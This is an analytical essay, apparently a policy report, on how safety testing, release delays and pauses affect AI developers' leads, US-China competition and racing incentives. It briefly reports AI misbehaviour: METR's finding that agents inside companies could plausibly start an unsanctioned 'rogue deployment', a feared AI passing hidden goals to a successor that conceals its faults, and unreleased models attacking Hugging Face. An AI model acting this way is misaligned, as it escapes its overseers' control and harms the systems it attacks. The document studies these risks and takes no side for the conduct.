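Google and Anthropic did not need GPT-6.1 Astra to make this progress, and OpenAI had revealed nothing about how it built the model. Independent work again best explains the two companies' releases. The interval between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra was about ten weeks, as long as the previous one, despite a second training pause and a cancelled release. This is mildly reassuring about how much pausing slows development. But a company can often finish an improved version of an existing model faster than a new generation, so the interval might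 have been shorter without the pause. Any damage to the largest training runs may also not appear until later models.

### Mixed motives and missing comparisons

Most of these delays could have had reasons other than safety. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have restricted Mythos partly because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at about half the price of the Mythos preview. The preview's higher price fits that explanation if it reflects a model that was expensive to run, but Anthropic could also have charged a few partners more simply because they were willing to pay.

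If Anthropic couldn't have served the public in April anyway, the safety decision caused less than 15 weeks of delay. *Behold Mythos!* also mentions observers who suspected Anthropic of using its warnings to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology. Such publicity could have won customers later and offset some of the lost sales. The government also influenced the length of the wait, since the White House reportedly urged Anthropic in April not to give more organisations access.

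OpenAI's motives are similarly hard to separate. At a staff meeting in September, chief executive Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause alongside rival developers. That same week, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because Astra was using so much computing power, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company this short of chips may be able to serve customers with some of the chips it frees by pausing training. It would then lose less revenue from the pause than a company with chips to spare, although its research would be delayed just as much.

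Nobody can observe what would have happened if the same developer had released the same model on time. The nearest comparison is between OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2026. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale with safeguards, while Anthropic limited Mythos, a model of similar hacking ability, to its partners. Seven weeks later Anthropic had the two highest-ranked models, so OpenAI's earlier launch had not put it ahead. This counts against the idea that a delay of a few months is ruinous, but it is only one comparison, and the companies also differed in their staff, computing power and models already under way. Anthropic might have gained more ground by releasing Mythos in April, or lost some by letting others start distilling it sooner.

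The comparison also depends on what the companies let outsiders test. Anthropic gave AISI a newer version of Mythos, which is how AISI discovered in May that the model had improved. Without that access, the April results would have remained the latest public evidence, and Anthropic would have appeared to have made no progress. Outsiders also can't tell what OpenAI's internal models could do in October, when its public ones fell to third place.

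## What if the developer keeps using the withheld model itself?

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos for 15 weeks before Fable 5 went on general sale. A delay like that can widen the leader's technological lead, because the leader can use its best model to help build the next one while rivals can neither distil it nor use it in their own research.

### Four months of exclusive use

Let g be the fraction by which the withheld model speeds up a company's AI development, compared with the best model it could otherwise use. If the leader releases the model immediately, rivals can use it too, and nobody gains on anybody else. If the leader waits d months, only the leader has the speed-up, either until the release or until a rival builds something equally good at month L. With this effect added to the earlier formula, the lead on the next model is

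min(L, d + m) + g × min(L, d) − p × d.

If g is 0.1 (an invented figure, chosen for easy arithmetic), the leader does 4.4 months' worth of work during a four-month delay and gains about 12 days. If p is 0.2, the delay also sets the leader back 0.8 months, so exclusive use makes up for half of that slowdown. It would make up for all of it if g were as large as p.

The advantage of exclusive use ends soon if a rival is close behind. OpenAI had a model with similar hacking ability no more than about five weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos. If g is 0.1, five weeks of exclusive use add less than four days to the developer's lead.

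The calculation also assumes that rivals would use the model for research if they could buy it. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on the state of the field, says most people at Google DeepMind may be using Anthropic's models. But Anthropic's Fable 5 has filters that detect work on frontier models, such as building the systems that train them. Anthropic says it added them partly because it feared speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. If the filters work, the leader keeps its research advantage after release and has less reason to delay.

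### How large is the speed-up?

Estimates from 2026 of how much AI raised the productivity of Anthropic's research staff vary widely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March poll of 130 of them, in which the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos as with no AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI made the staff only about 1.55 times as productive.

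Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much AI speeds up researchers' work from code output rather than opinions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much code per day as they had before 2025. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives a speed-up of the square root of 8, or 2.83. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 because AI probably helps most with the less important code. If AI also writes almost twice as many lines to do the same job, the estimate falls to about 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

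Faster staff don't make AI progress equally fast, because experiments also need chips. Redwood Research suggests that if staff work s times as fast, AI progress speeds up by a factor of

⅔ × s^0.55 + ⅓.

The exponent is below 1 because researchers still have to share the same computing power. The final third represents progress from larger training runs, which faster staff don't speed up. The table applies this formula to the three estimates.

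| Estimate | Speed of staff | Speed of AI progress | Extra progress in four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 1.55 times | 1.18 times | 0.7 months |
| Kwa | 2.5 times | 1.44 times | 1.7 months |
| Anthropic's staff poll | 4 times | 1.75 times | 3 months |

The formula is itself a guess. Redwood Research considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the staff poll's figure between 1.3 and 2.1.

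More importantly, the table compares a company that has AI with one that has none, whereas the leader's rivals also have good models. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's researchers had said in February that Claude Opus 4.6, which was publicly available, doubled their output. By the formula, a company with Mythos would then progress about a third faster than one with Opus 4.6 and gain 1.3 months in four. That is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In one METR experiment, programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. On Redwood Research's estimate, g must be below 0.18, because the estimated 18 percent gain is relative to having no AI at all.

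The evidence that the models themselves are improving faster is also mixed. The think tank IFP reports that Anthropic's tests show faster progress since Mythos, but that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up as of August. In September, Anthropic said Mythos 5.1's effect on the company's research was in line with current trends.

The advantage may grow as models improve. Anthropic's code output per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring. Anthropic says reviewing this code has become a bottleneck, so output may grow faster than progress. But if AI takes over most of the research, g could rise far above 0.1, and a few months of exclusive use could be worth more than most leads measured so far.

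### The argument against delaying only the release

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the most dangerous step may come before the release. Suppose a company has an AI that can do research by itself, and uses it to build a more capable successor. If the first AI has harmful goals or secretly serves a few people, it can pass those goals or loyalties on to its successor. Testing the successor before release may be too late, because the successor might hide its faults or outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back. The company would need to act before giving the first AI control of its research.

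Meanwhile, the public sees only older models. Officials have less time to notice what is coming, outside safety researchers can't study the strongest systems, and one company has abilities nobody else has. Rivals who can't tell how far ahead the leader is may also find it harder to agree on restraint. The author therefore criticises rules, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, that could delay public release without restricting internal use. The author thinks giving partners early access helps a little but misses most of the benefits of a full release.

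Competition limits this gap. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale 58 days after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos, so on ordinary hacking tests the public was about 8 weeks behind Anthropic rather than 15. Competition no longer limits the gap when every leading developer withholds its newest model at once, as in late June 2026, when customers could buy neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6.

One of the author's two main objections to the argument is that a public model can help criminals or terrorists. The author thinks delay probably reduces this danger over weeks or months, but that the effect over one to five years is unclear. Defenders also learn from having the model, and a series of small releases prepares society better than one large jump. A company could keep the public permanently behind to protect defenders, but that would be expensive and would risk a sudden jump if the policy failed.

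The other objection is that rivals can distil a released model or use it to automate their own research. The author calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, but tentatively favours release on balance. The author doesn't try to measure either effect.

The essay proposes delaying internal use and development as well. Its author would even prefer companies to release models that can do most AI research publicly before using them in their own research. Delaying internal use and development would set the leader back more than a release delay does, as the table shows for a four-month delay with m at 3 and the invented values of g and p used above. All figures are in months.

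| Lead on next model | Internal use continues | No internal use | Development also stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant rival (L = 6) | 5.6 | 5.2 | 2 |
| Close rival (L = 2) | 1.4 | 1.2 | −2 |

Giving up internal use sets the leader back by less than half a month in either case. Stopping development sets it back by more than another three months, and a close rival then overtakes it. Anthropic similarly objects that one developer pausing alone would change who is in front without giving the world a way to slow down together. At current speed-ups, a developer could keep a withheld model out of its own research and lose fairly little time. The delay would grow as models took over more of the work, which is also when the author's argument for keeping the model out would be strongest.

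### What METR found inside four companies

The strongest evidence on the risks of internal use comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and told it how staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole, independently of any release, so it could examine models that weren't close to launch.

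METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected shutting one down to become substantially harder within months.

The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July were unreleased, so a model can still do harm while it is held back from customers.

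METR recommends that outsiders regularly assess internal use across the industry. Its own project was limited as a check on the companies because any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and all of them could remove confidential information. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't central to its findings, because it depends on good relations with the companies.

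### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave companies that maintain important software early access to Mythos so they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. In the project's first weeks, Mythos found more than 10,000 serious flaws in various companies' software.

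In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use game theory to work out how long such a head start should last. In their model, a defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better AI model raises the chance that a step succeeds. A step with probability k of succeeding each week takes 1/k weeks on average.

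With Mythos, an attacker has a 31 percent chance each week of finding the flaw and then a 26 percent chance each week of writing the exploit, so the two steps take about seven weeks on average. The table gives average times for a single flaw, calculated from the paper's probabilities. It leaves out attackers who work backwards from a finished patch, whom the full model includes.

| Who has Mythos | Defender ships a patch | Attacker has a working exploit |
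|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model doubles the attacker's advantage, from a week and a half to three weeks. If only the defender has it, the defender is ahead by a week and a half, which Landolt and colleagues call a protective gap. Users then need about nine more weeks to install the patch, so a longer head start protects more of them.

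The developer has to weigh this benefit against what it loses by waiting. Landolt and colleagues measure both in the same unit, the damage from one week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw, and set the developer's loss at 0.05 units a week. The best head start is then 12 weeks when there is one flaw to repair and 24 weeks when there are two. The 24-week head start saves defenders 3.48 units, while the developer loses 1.2. Anthropic's partners had Mythos for nine weeks before Fable 5 came out.

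These numbers of weeks are unreliable because Landolt and colleagues had no data on how much a developer loses by waiting, and a larger loss makes the best head start shorter. They also got the weekly probabilities by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts. The general result, that some head start is best, is more reliable because it held in 80 to 95 percent of the trials in which they varied those probabilities.

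Their model also assumes only one AI developer, so attackers can't get a similar model elsewhere. But GPT-5.5 went on sale 16 days after the Mythos preview began, and any attacker who got around its safeguards had a model about as good as the defenders'. A developer with a close rival therefore can't count on giving defenders 24 weeks. Even a developer without a rival may choose too short a head start, as Landolt and colleagues point out, because it bears the cost of waiting while much of the benefit goes to others.

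A developer can extend the head start without holding back its product. Anthropic could start selling the model to everyone in June and still reserve its full hacking ability for vetted defenders, because Fable 5 has safeguards against hacking that Mythos 5 lacks. This would work at least as long as the safeguards held.

A delay's effect on the leader's lead is separate from its effect on safety. A leader best protects its lead by withholding a model from release while still using it in its own research, but this does nothing about the dangers METR examined inside the companies. Sharing the model with defenders can make software safer whether or not the leader stays ahead.

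## Would testing delays let Chinese developers overtake American ones?

An American law could make OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all test for equally long, so that none of them fell behind the others, but it couldn't make DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai wait. Chinese developers would keep working while American models were being tested. Open-weight models are only four to nine months behind, so the United States could delay only briefly without risking its lead. If AI soon does most AI research, a country that falls behind may also find it very hard to catch up.

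Senior American officials hold versions of this view. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies to be accountable for what they build but stressed staying ahead, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper article that cites Reuters. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), from the same newspaper, reports that when reporters asked President Donald Trump about slowing down, he replied that the United States was "leading China in AI" and should stay ahead.

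There is some reason to think China won't wait. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum in December that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Experts also thought Trump and Xi Jinping were unlikely to agree on a joint slowdown (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown*).

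Johnson and Trump were reacting to calls to slow development itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for this on September 12, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed within a day. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei shares the officials' fear, and wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger", according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). But he responded by asking Washington to keep powerful chips from China, which would give American companies more room to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg's warning about slowing releases "even by a month" is the one that applies directly to testing.

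### What safety rules cost beside the chip advantage

The writer Scott Alexander quantified the objection in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). Alexander starts from computing power, because a model's quality depends mainly on how much computing power the developer uses to train it. The United States had about ten times as much as China, which Alexander estimates is equivalent to a lead of one to two years.

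The safety laws then under discussion mostly required companies to publish safety policies and test for catastrophic abilities. Alexander estimated that the tests alone would add 0.1 percent to training costs. People at AI companies suggested 1 percent in total, because most of the burden would come from complexity, staff time and delay. A second round of rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1 percent. With both sets of rules in place, an American company that could have trained a model 10 times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as large.

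If a tenfold advantage gives a lead of 12 to 24 months, and each doubling of the advantage adds the same amount of time, the drop from 10 to 9.8 shortens the lead by three to six days. Even rules that added 20 percent to costs would shorten it by only one to two months.

Chip sales matter far more by the same measure. Alexander cites projections that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. If Washington also let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, the advantage would fall to about 2 to 1. Alexander complains that some of the loudest critics of safety rules supported such sales, including David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser.

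Safety rules might help America keep its lead. California's SB 53 makes developers disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. Alexander presents these benefits as possible and doesn't estimate how large they would be.

The estimate's main weakness is that it measures only money, and a cheap test can still take four weeks, giving a rival that much time to catch up. But if only a fifth of the delay carries over to the next model, as in the earlier examples, the technological lead shrinks by about six days, which is no worse than Alexander's figure.

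### Do the figures still hold in late 2026?

The American advantage in chips is at least as large as Alexander thought. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They estimated that it has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much. This ratio is very uncertain, and their range for Horinger implies that it could be anywhere from 8 to about 32. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

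The gap in new chips is even wider. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei.

The table uses two growth rates to convert these ratios into the time China would need to reach today's American level. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

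| Comparison | American advantage | Time at 3.3 times a year | Time at 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's national total | 10 times | 23 months | 30 months |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 times | 27 months | 35 months |
| Nvidia's output and Huawei's | 25 times | 32 months | 42 months |

So a tenfold advantage is worth about two years or more, at or above the top of Alexander's range.

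Some evidence points to a smaller gap. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count 56 gigawatts of data centres in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of only 2.3. But many data centres don't run AI, and Huawei's chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's. In *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, James (2026) reports that Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. Cottier and Bye searched China's main hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which has 286 megawatts for AI. Either most of Z.ai's gigawatt was not yet in use or their search missed the site.

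Alexander's estimate that safety costs 1 or 2 percent is harder to check. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. But OpenAI monitors only part of what its chips do, so monitoring probably uses well under 20 percent of the company's total computing power.

Alexander's weakest assumption is that an advantage in chips carries over to models. A two-year lead in chips has produced a lead of four to nine months in models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year despite the chip gap. American companies use many of their chips to serve customers, while Chinese developers distil American models and rent American chips abroad. Alexander is right that testing uses up little of the American lead, but that lead is shorter than the essay supposes.

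### Could chip controls buy more time?

Anthropic's *2028* paper argues that if the United States closes those two routes, its chip advantage could give it a lead of 12 to 24 months in 2028. It calls on Congress and the administration to stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese use of data centres abroad and punish distillation. If the government does nothing, the paper predicts that Chinese models will be only a few months behind that year.

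The paper doesn't calculate the 12 to 24 months, but it cites a study in which tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If computing power grows 3.3 times a year, that is a 24-month lead. The top of the range is therefore plausible if the lead in models comes to match the lead in chips more closely than it does now.

Anthropic also thinks a long lead would make testing easier, because in a close race companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent checks, and governments might hesitate to regulate them. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, according to the paper.

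The political scientist Jeffrey Ding challenges seven of the paper's assumptions in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding mostly disputes what a lead is worth, and says less about how long it would be. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, but in January 2025 Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic also says armies could put new AI abilities to use within weeks, but Ding has found that earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, took decades to change economies and armed forces. Ding also does not accept that China would adopt AI faster, because Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

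If Ding is right about adoption, losing a month or two to testing would hardly affect national power. The history of electricity is a weaker guide to hacking, because Claude Mythos found thousands of serious software flaws within weeks of its release to its first partners. A few months' lead in hacking could matter a great deal.

Ding also warns that chip controls may push China to build its own chips sooner and make it less willing to cooperate on safety. Chinese chipmaking is still far behind, however. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much specialised AI-chip memory as China itself supplies in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

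### The rule on renting chips abroad

In November 2026 the United States adopted one of the measures Anthropic wanted. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule said it should stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get around chip restrictions (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, less than 1 percent of Horinger's capacity. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from November 19 to get a licence.

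Moonshot may suffer most, because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. It has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. People familiar with the company told Reuters that the interval could grow to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A one-year interval would put K4 in mid-2027, about six months late. 陳 (2026) reports in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* that chips inside China couldn't make up for the lost computing.

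Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The chip rule could delay the release into 2027.

Unnamed people made these forecasts within days of the rule taking effect, and the companies are already adapting. Moonshot has rented more computing power in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on November 23 and says its new design performs like models three or four times its size.

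### Could the United States slow down alone?

*America First* points out that two popular claims conflict. One is that China will overtake the United States if American companies slow down, and the other is that Chinese developers progress mainly by borrowing from public American models. If the second is true, the United States could slow both countries without a treaty, while its companies kept their lead by improving their internal models.

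The best reply is that Chinese developers may copy because it is cheap, even though they could do more of their own research. *America First* grants that they invented several techniques that American companies now use. If American releases slowed, Chinese companies could spend more on research. They could also look for other models to copy, as Moonshot did when it turned to Google's and Meta's after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences.

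The events of November give both sides some support. Blocking distillation seems to have delayed GLM-5.5, so Chinese progress depends partly on American models. But Z.ai still released a new model that month, so the dependence is far from complete.

By the earlier formula, a short delay helps the leader only if h, the share of the delay that carries over to the rival's next model, is larger than p, the share that carries over to the leader's. *America First* in effect assumes that h is larger. This is reasonable for a release delay, because p is probably small. In a full development pause p is 1, so even if China were completely dependent and h were also 1, the lead would only stay the same. If h were a half, a four-month American pause would shorten the lead by two months.

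### When the objection starts to bite

The table shows the share of the technological lead that a delay would use up if Chinese developers didn't slow down at all. It uses four leads: Epoch AI's average for open models, the middle of the range on private benchmarks, and one and two years, which are the ends of both Anthropic's hoped-for range and Alexander's range.

| American lead | Four-week release delay, p = 0.2 | Four-week development pause | Six-month development pause |
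|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5% | 23% | 150% |
| 9 months | 2% | 10% | 67% |
| 12 months | 2% | 8% | 50% |
| 24 months | 1% | 4% | 25% |

A single four-week test wouldn't let China overtake the United States on any of these estimates. A pause in development becomes a serious risk much sooner than a testing delay does. A two-month pause would use up half of a four-month lead, and a four-month pause would use up all of it. A nine-month lead would be half gone after four and a half months. With a two-year lead, American companies could stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead, which is why Amodei wants chip controls and a slowdown together.

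The true lead could be shorter than four months. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models proprietary, so open models may make China look further behind than it is. But catching up is easier than overtaking. A Chinese developer that caught up with a paused American one would have nothing left to copy and would have to advance the frontier with far fewer chips.

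The objection is stronger for repeated tests than for a single one. A company that releases five flagship models a year and tests each for four weeks would lose about six days each time, or 28 days a year. If it never made up that time, a four-month lead would be gone in a little over four years. But Chinese developers also hold models back, as Z.ai planned to do for two weeks with GLM-5.3. And if the rule on renting chips delays Kimi K4 by six months, Moonshot will lose as much time as an American company would lose in more than six years of such tests. Chinese companies that don't rely on rented chips would lose less.

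## When does the fear of being overtaken make skipping tests pay?

A developer may skip a test that would be only a small burden because it expects its rivals to skip theirs. In most of the formal models that economists and political scientists have built of races between developers, a developer benefits from cutting corners if winning is worth more to it than its own share of the added danger. In some, it benefits only if rivals cut corners too. But most of the models describe slower development rather than a delayed release.

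### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

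Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5, both know this, and e is 0.5. If A chose complete safety, B could win with a safety level just under 0.7. B would prefer this, because winning that way is worth nearly 0.7 to it, while a safe win for A is worth only 0.5. A therefore has to lower its safety until B no longer wants to beat it. If A's safety level is s, B can win with a level just under s − 0.3, which is worth nearly s − 0.3 to it, or let A win and get 0.5 × s. The two payoffs are equal when s is 0.6, so A chooses 0.6 and wins, and the probability of disaster is 40 percent.

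In general, the winner's safety level is the gap in capability divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. A smaller gap or more enmity therefore makes a disaster more likely.

| Gap in capability | Disaster if e = 0.5 | Disaster if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

Adding teams raises the danger because the best team is likely to have a closer rival. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is a third with two teams and a quarter with three. When e is 1, adding the third team raises the average probability of disaster from 67 to 75 percent.

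According to *Racing to the precipice*, knowing more about rivals also increases the danger. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50 percent instead of 67 percent. This is because a team that doesn't know where it stands gains only a small chance of winning by cutting safety a little, while a leader that knows its rival is just behind has to cut safety almost to zero. By this logic, public rankings that put OpenAI and Anthropic a point apart add to the pressure to skip tests.

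However, each team in this model chooses only once, so it can't slow down in response to a rival's restraint. This restriction greatly influences the effect of information.

### Deploying now or waiting to learn more

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about rival states, comes closer to modeling the decision to delay a release. In each period, each player can deploy a risky technology, deploy a weaker version that is safer but less likely to win, or wait until they understand the technology better. Players are as likely to learn something new while waiting as after a failed attempt, so waiting doesn't slow their research. A disaster lowers each player's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is again the enmity and is always below 1.

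Stafford and colleagues find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one of their examples, e is 0.3 and one player is a step ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster, both players hold off, and they use a weaker version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17 and 20 percent, only the laggard holds off. Below 17 percent, both always deploy the most powerful version they can. Lowering the risk from just above 20 percent to just below 17 can make a disaster more likely, because both players stop holding off. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements do reduce the total risk.

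A close race is the most dangerous one in the table above, but not in every case. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance, the laggard waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners because it can't win otherwise, and the danger falls when it catches up. Boeing was in roughly that position when it rushed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus. More enmity never reduces the danger in this model.

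For AI developers, this suggests watching the company just behind the leaders at least as closely as the leaders. But the result depends on how bad the players think losing would be. A company that can recover with its next model has much less reason to gamble than a state that fears permanent defeat.

### Two firms that would both rather slow down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms adjust their speed continuously, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a constant speed g, below full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. At full speed, a firm's own development raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's development lowers them at the smaller rate β.

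Two firms that start at the threshold can pace themselves, which means developing at speed g and running no risk, or they can race. If the risk of disaster above the threshold is a constant λ a year, there are three possible results:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, they can sustain pacing, and endless racing is no longer an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone).
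- If λ is between these values, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

Suppose α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent and g is one half. The two cutoffs are then 5 and 10 percent. Both firms' profits grow 5 points a year faster if they race together than if they pace together, so they prefer to race if the risk is below 5 percent. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up 10 points of growth, which is worthwhile only if the risk is above 10 percent. Between the cutoffs, each firm wants to pace only if the other does.

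The cutoffs are higher when profits respond more strongly to capability, so firms slow down on a very lucrative technology only if it is very dangerous. Faster safety research lowers the cutoffs. If g were three-quarters, they would be 2.5 and 5 percent.

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is ahead gives up its entire technological lead by waiting while the follower develops at full speed and catches up. The leader accepts this because both firms then stay safe. If it expects its rival to keep racing after drawing level, it does better to race at once. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader's expected profits from waiting and from racing at once differ by only 1.5 percent, so a small change in what it believes about its rival could reverse the decision.

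### What firms can see and what they believe

Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. If a rival sees a firm's capability only after a lag of L, the firm can race in secret and gain a lead of (1 − g) × L before the rival can respond. Claude Mythos was released to the public 15 weeks after its first internal use. With a lag of that length and g at one half, the lead would be seven and a half weeks of full-speed work.

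Between the two cutoffs, pacing therefore lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the rates above, a risk of 7.5 percent a year and a discount rate of 12 percent (the rate at which firms mark down future profits), the limit is about eight and a half years. If all these rates were ten times as high, it would be about ten months. The figures are invented, but they show that firms need to see each other's progress sooner when the industry moves faster.

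A release delay lengthens the lag unless the developer tells outsiders what it has built, so delaying a release for safety can make rivals less willing to slow their own development. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, with access to internal models, could shorten the lag.

Firms' beliefs about their rivals' intentions also matter. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and analyses two firms that can each permanently stop development. Each suspects that the other may be a type that never stops, and if its rival does stop, it finds out only after a random delay.

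If trust is low, both firms race until a disaster happens. If trust is intermediate, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection usually helps, but at intermediate trust a moderate improvement can make things worse, because each firm then prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping first.

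These results are consistent with the finding that information is dangerous. In a race with only one decision, a leader that knows its rival is close can respond only by taking more risk. Firms that compete repeatedly can also use information to check that a rival is keeping to a slower pace. A ranking that shows only how close two companies are could increase the pressure on both, while a report that one has slowed down could reduce it.

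### One lab's restraint and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much a common rule would slow competing labs. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to research into more capable models. The race runs from an AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

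| Case | Computing used for research | Time to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab adopts the common rule's share | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at the others | Differs by lab | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row consists of assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into research. Gan also assumes a size for the prize, then adjusts how strongly it depends on finishing early until the labs in the model choose to put that half into research. The other rows are calculated from the model, so they are only as reliable as these assumptions.

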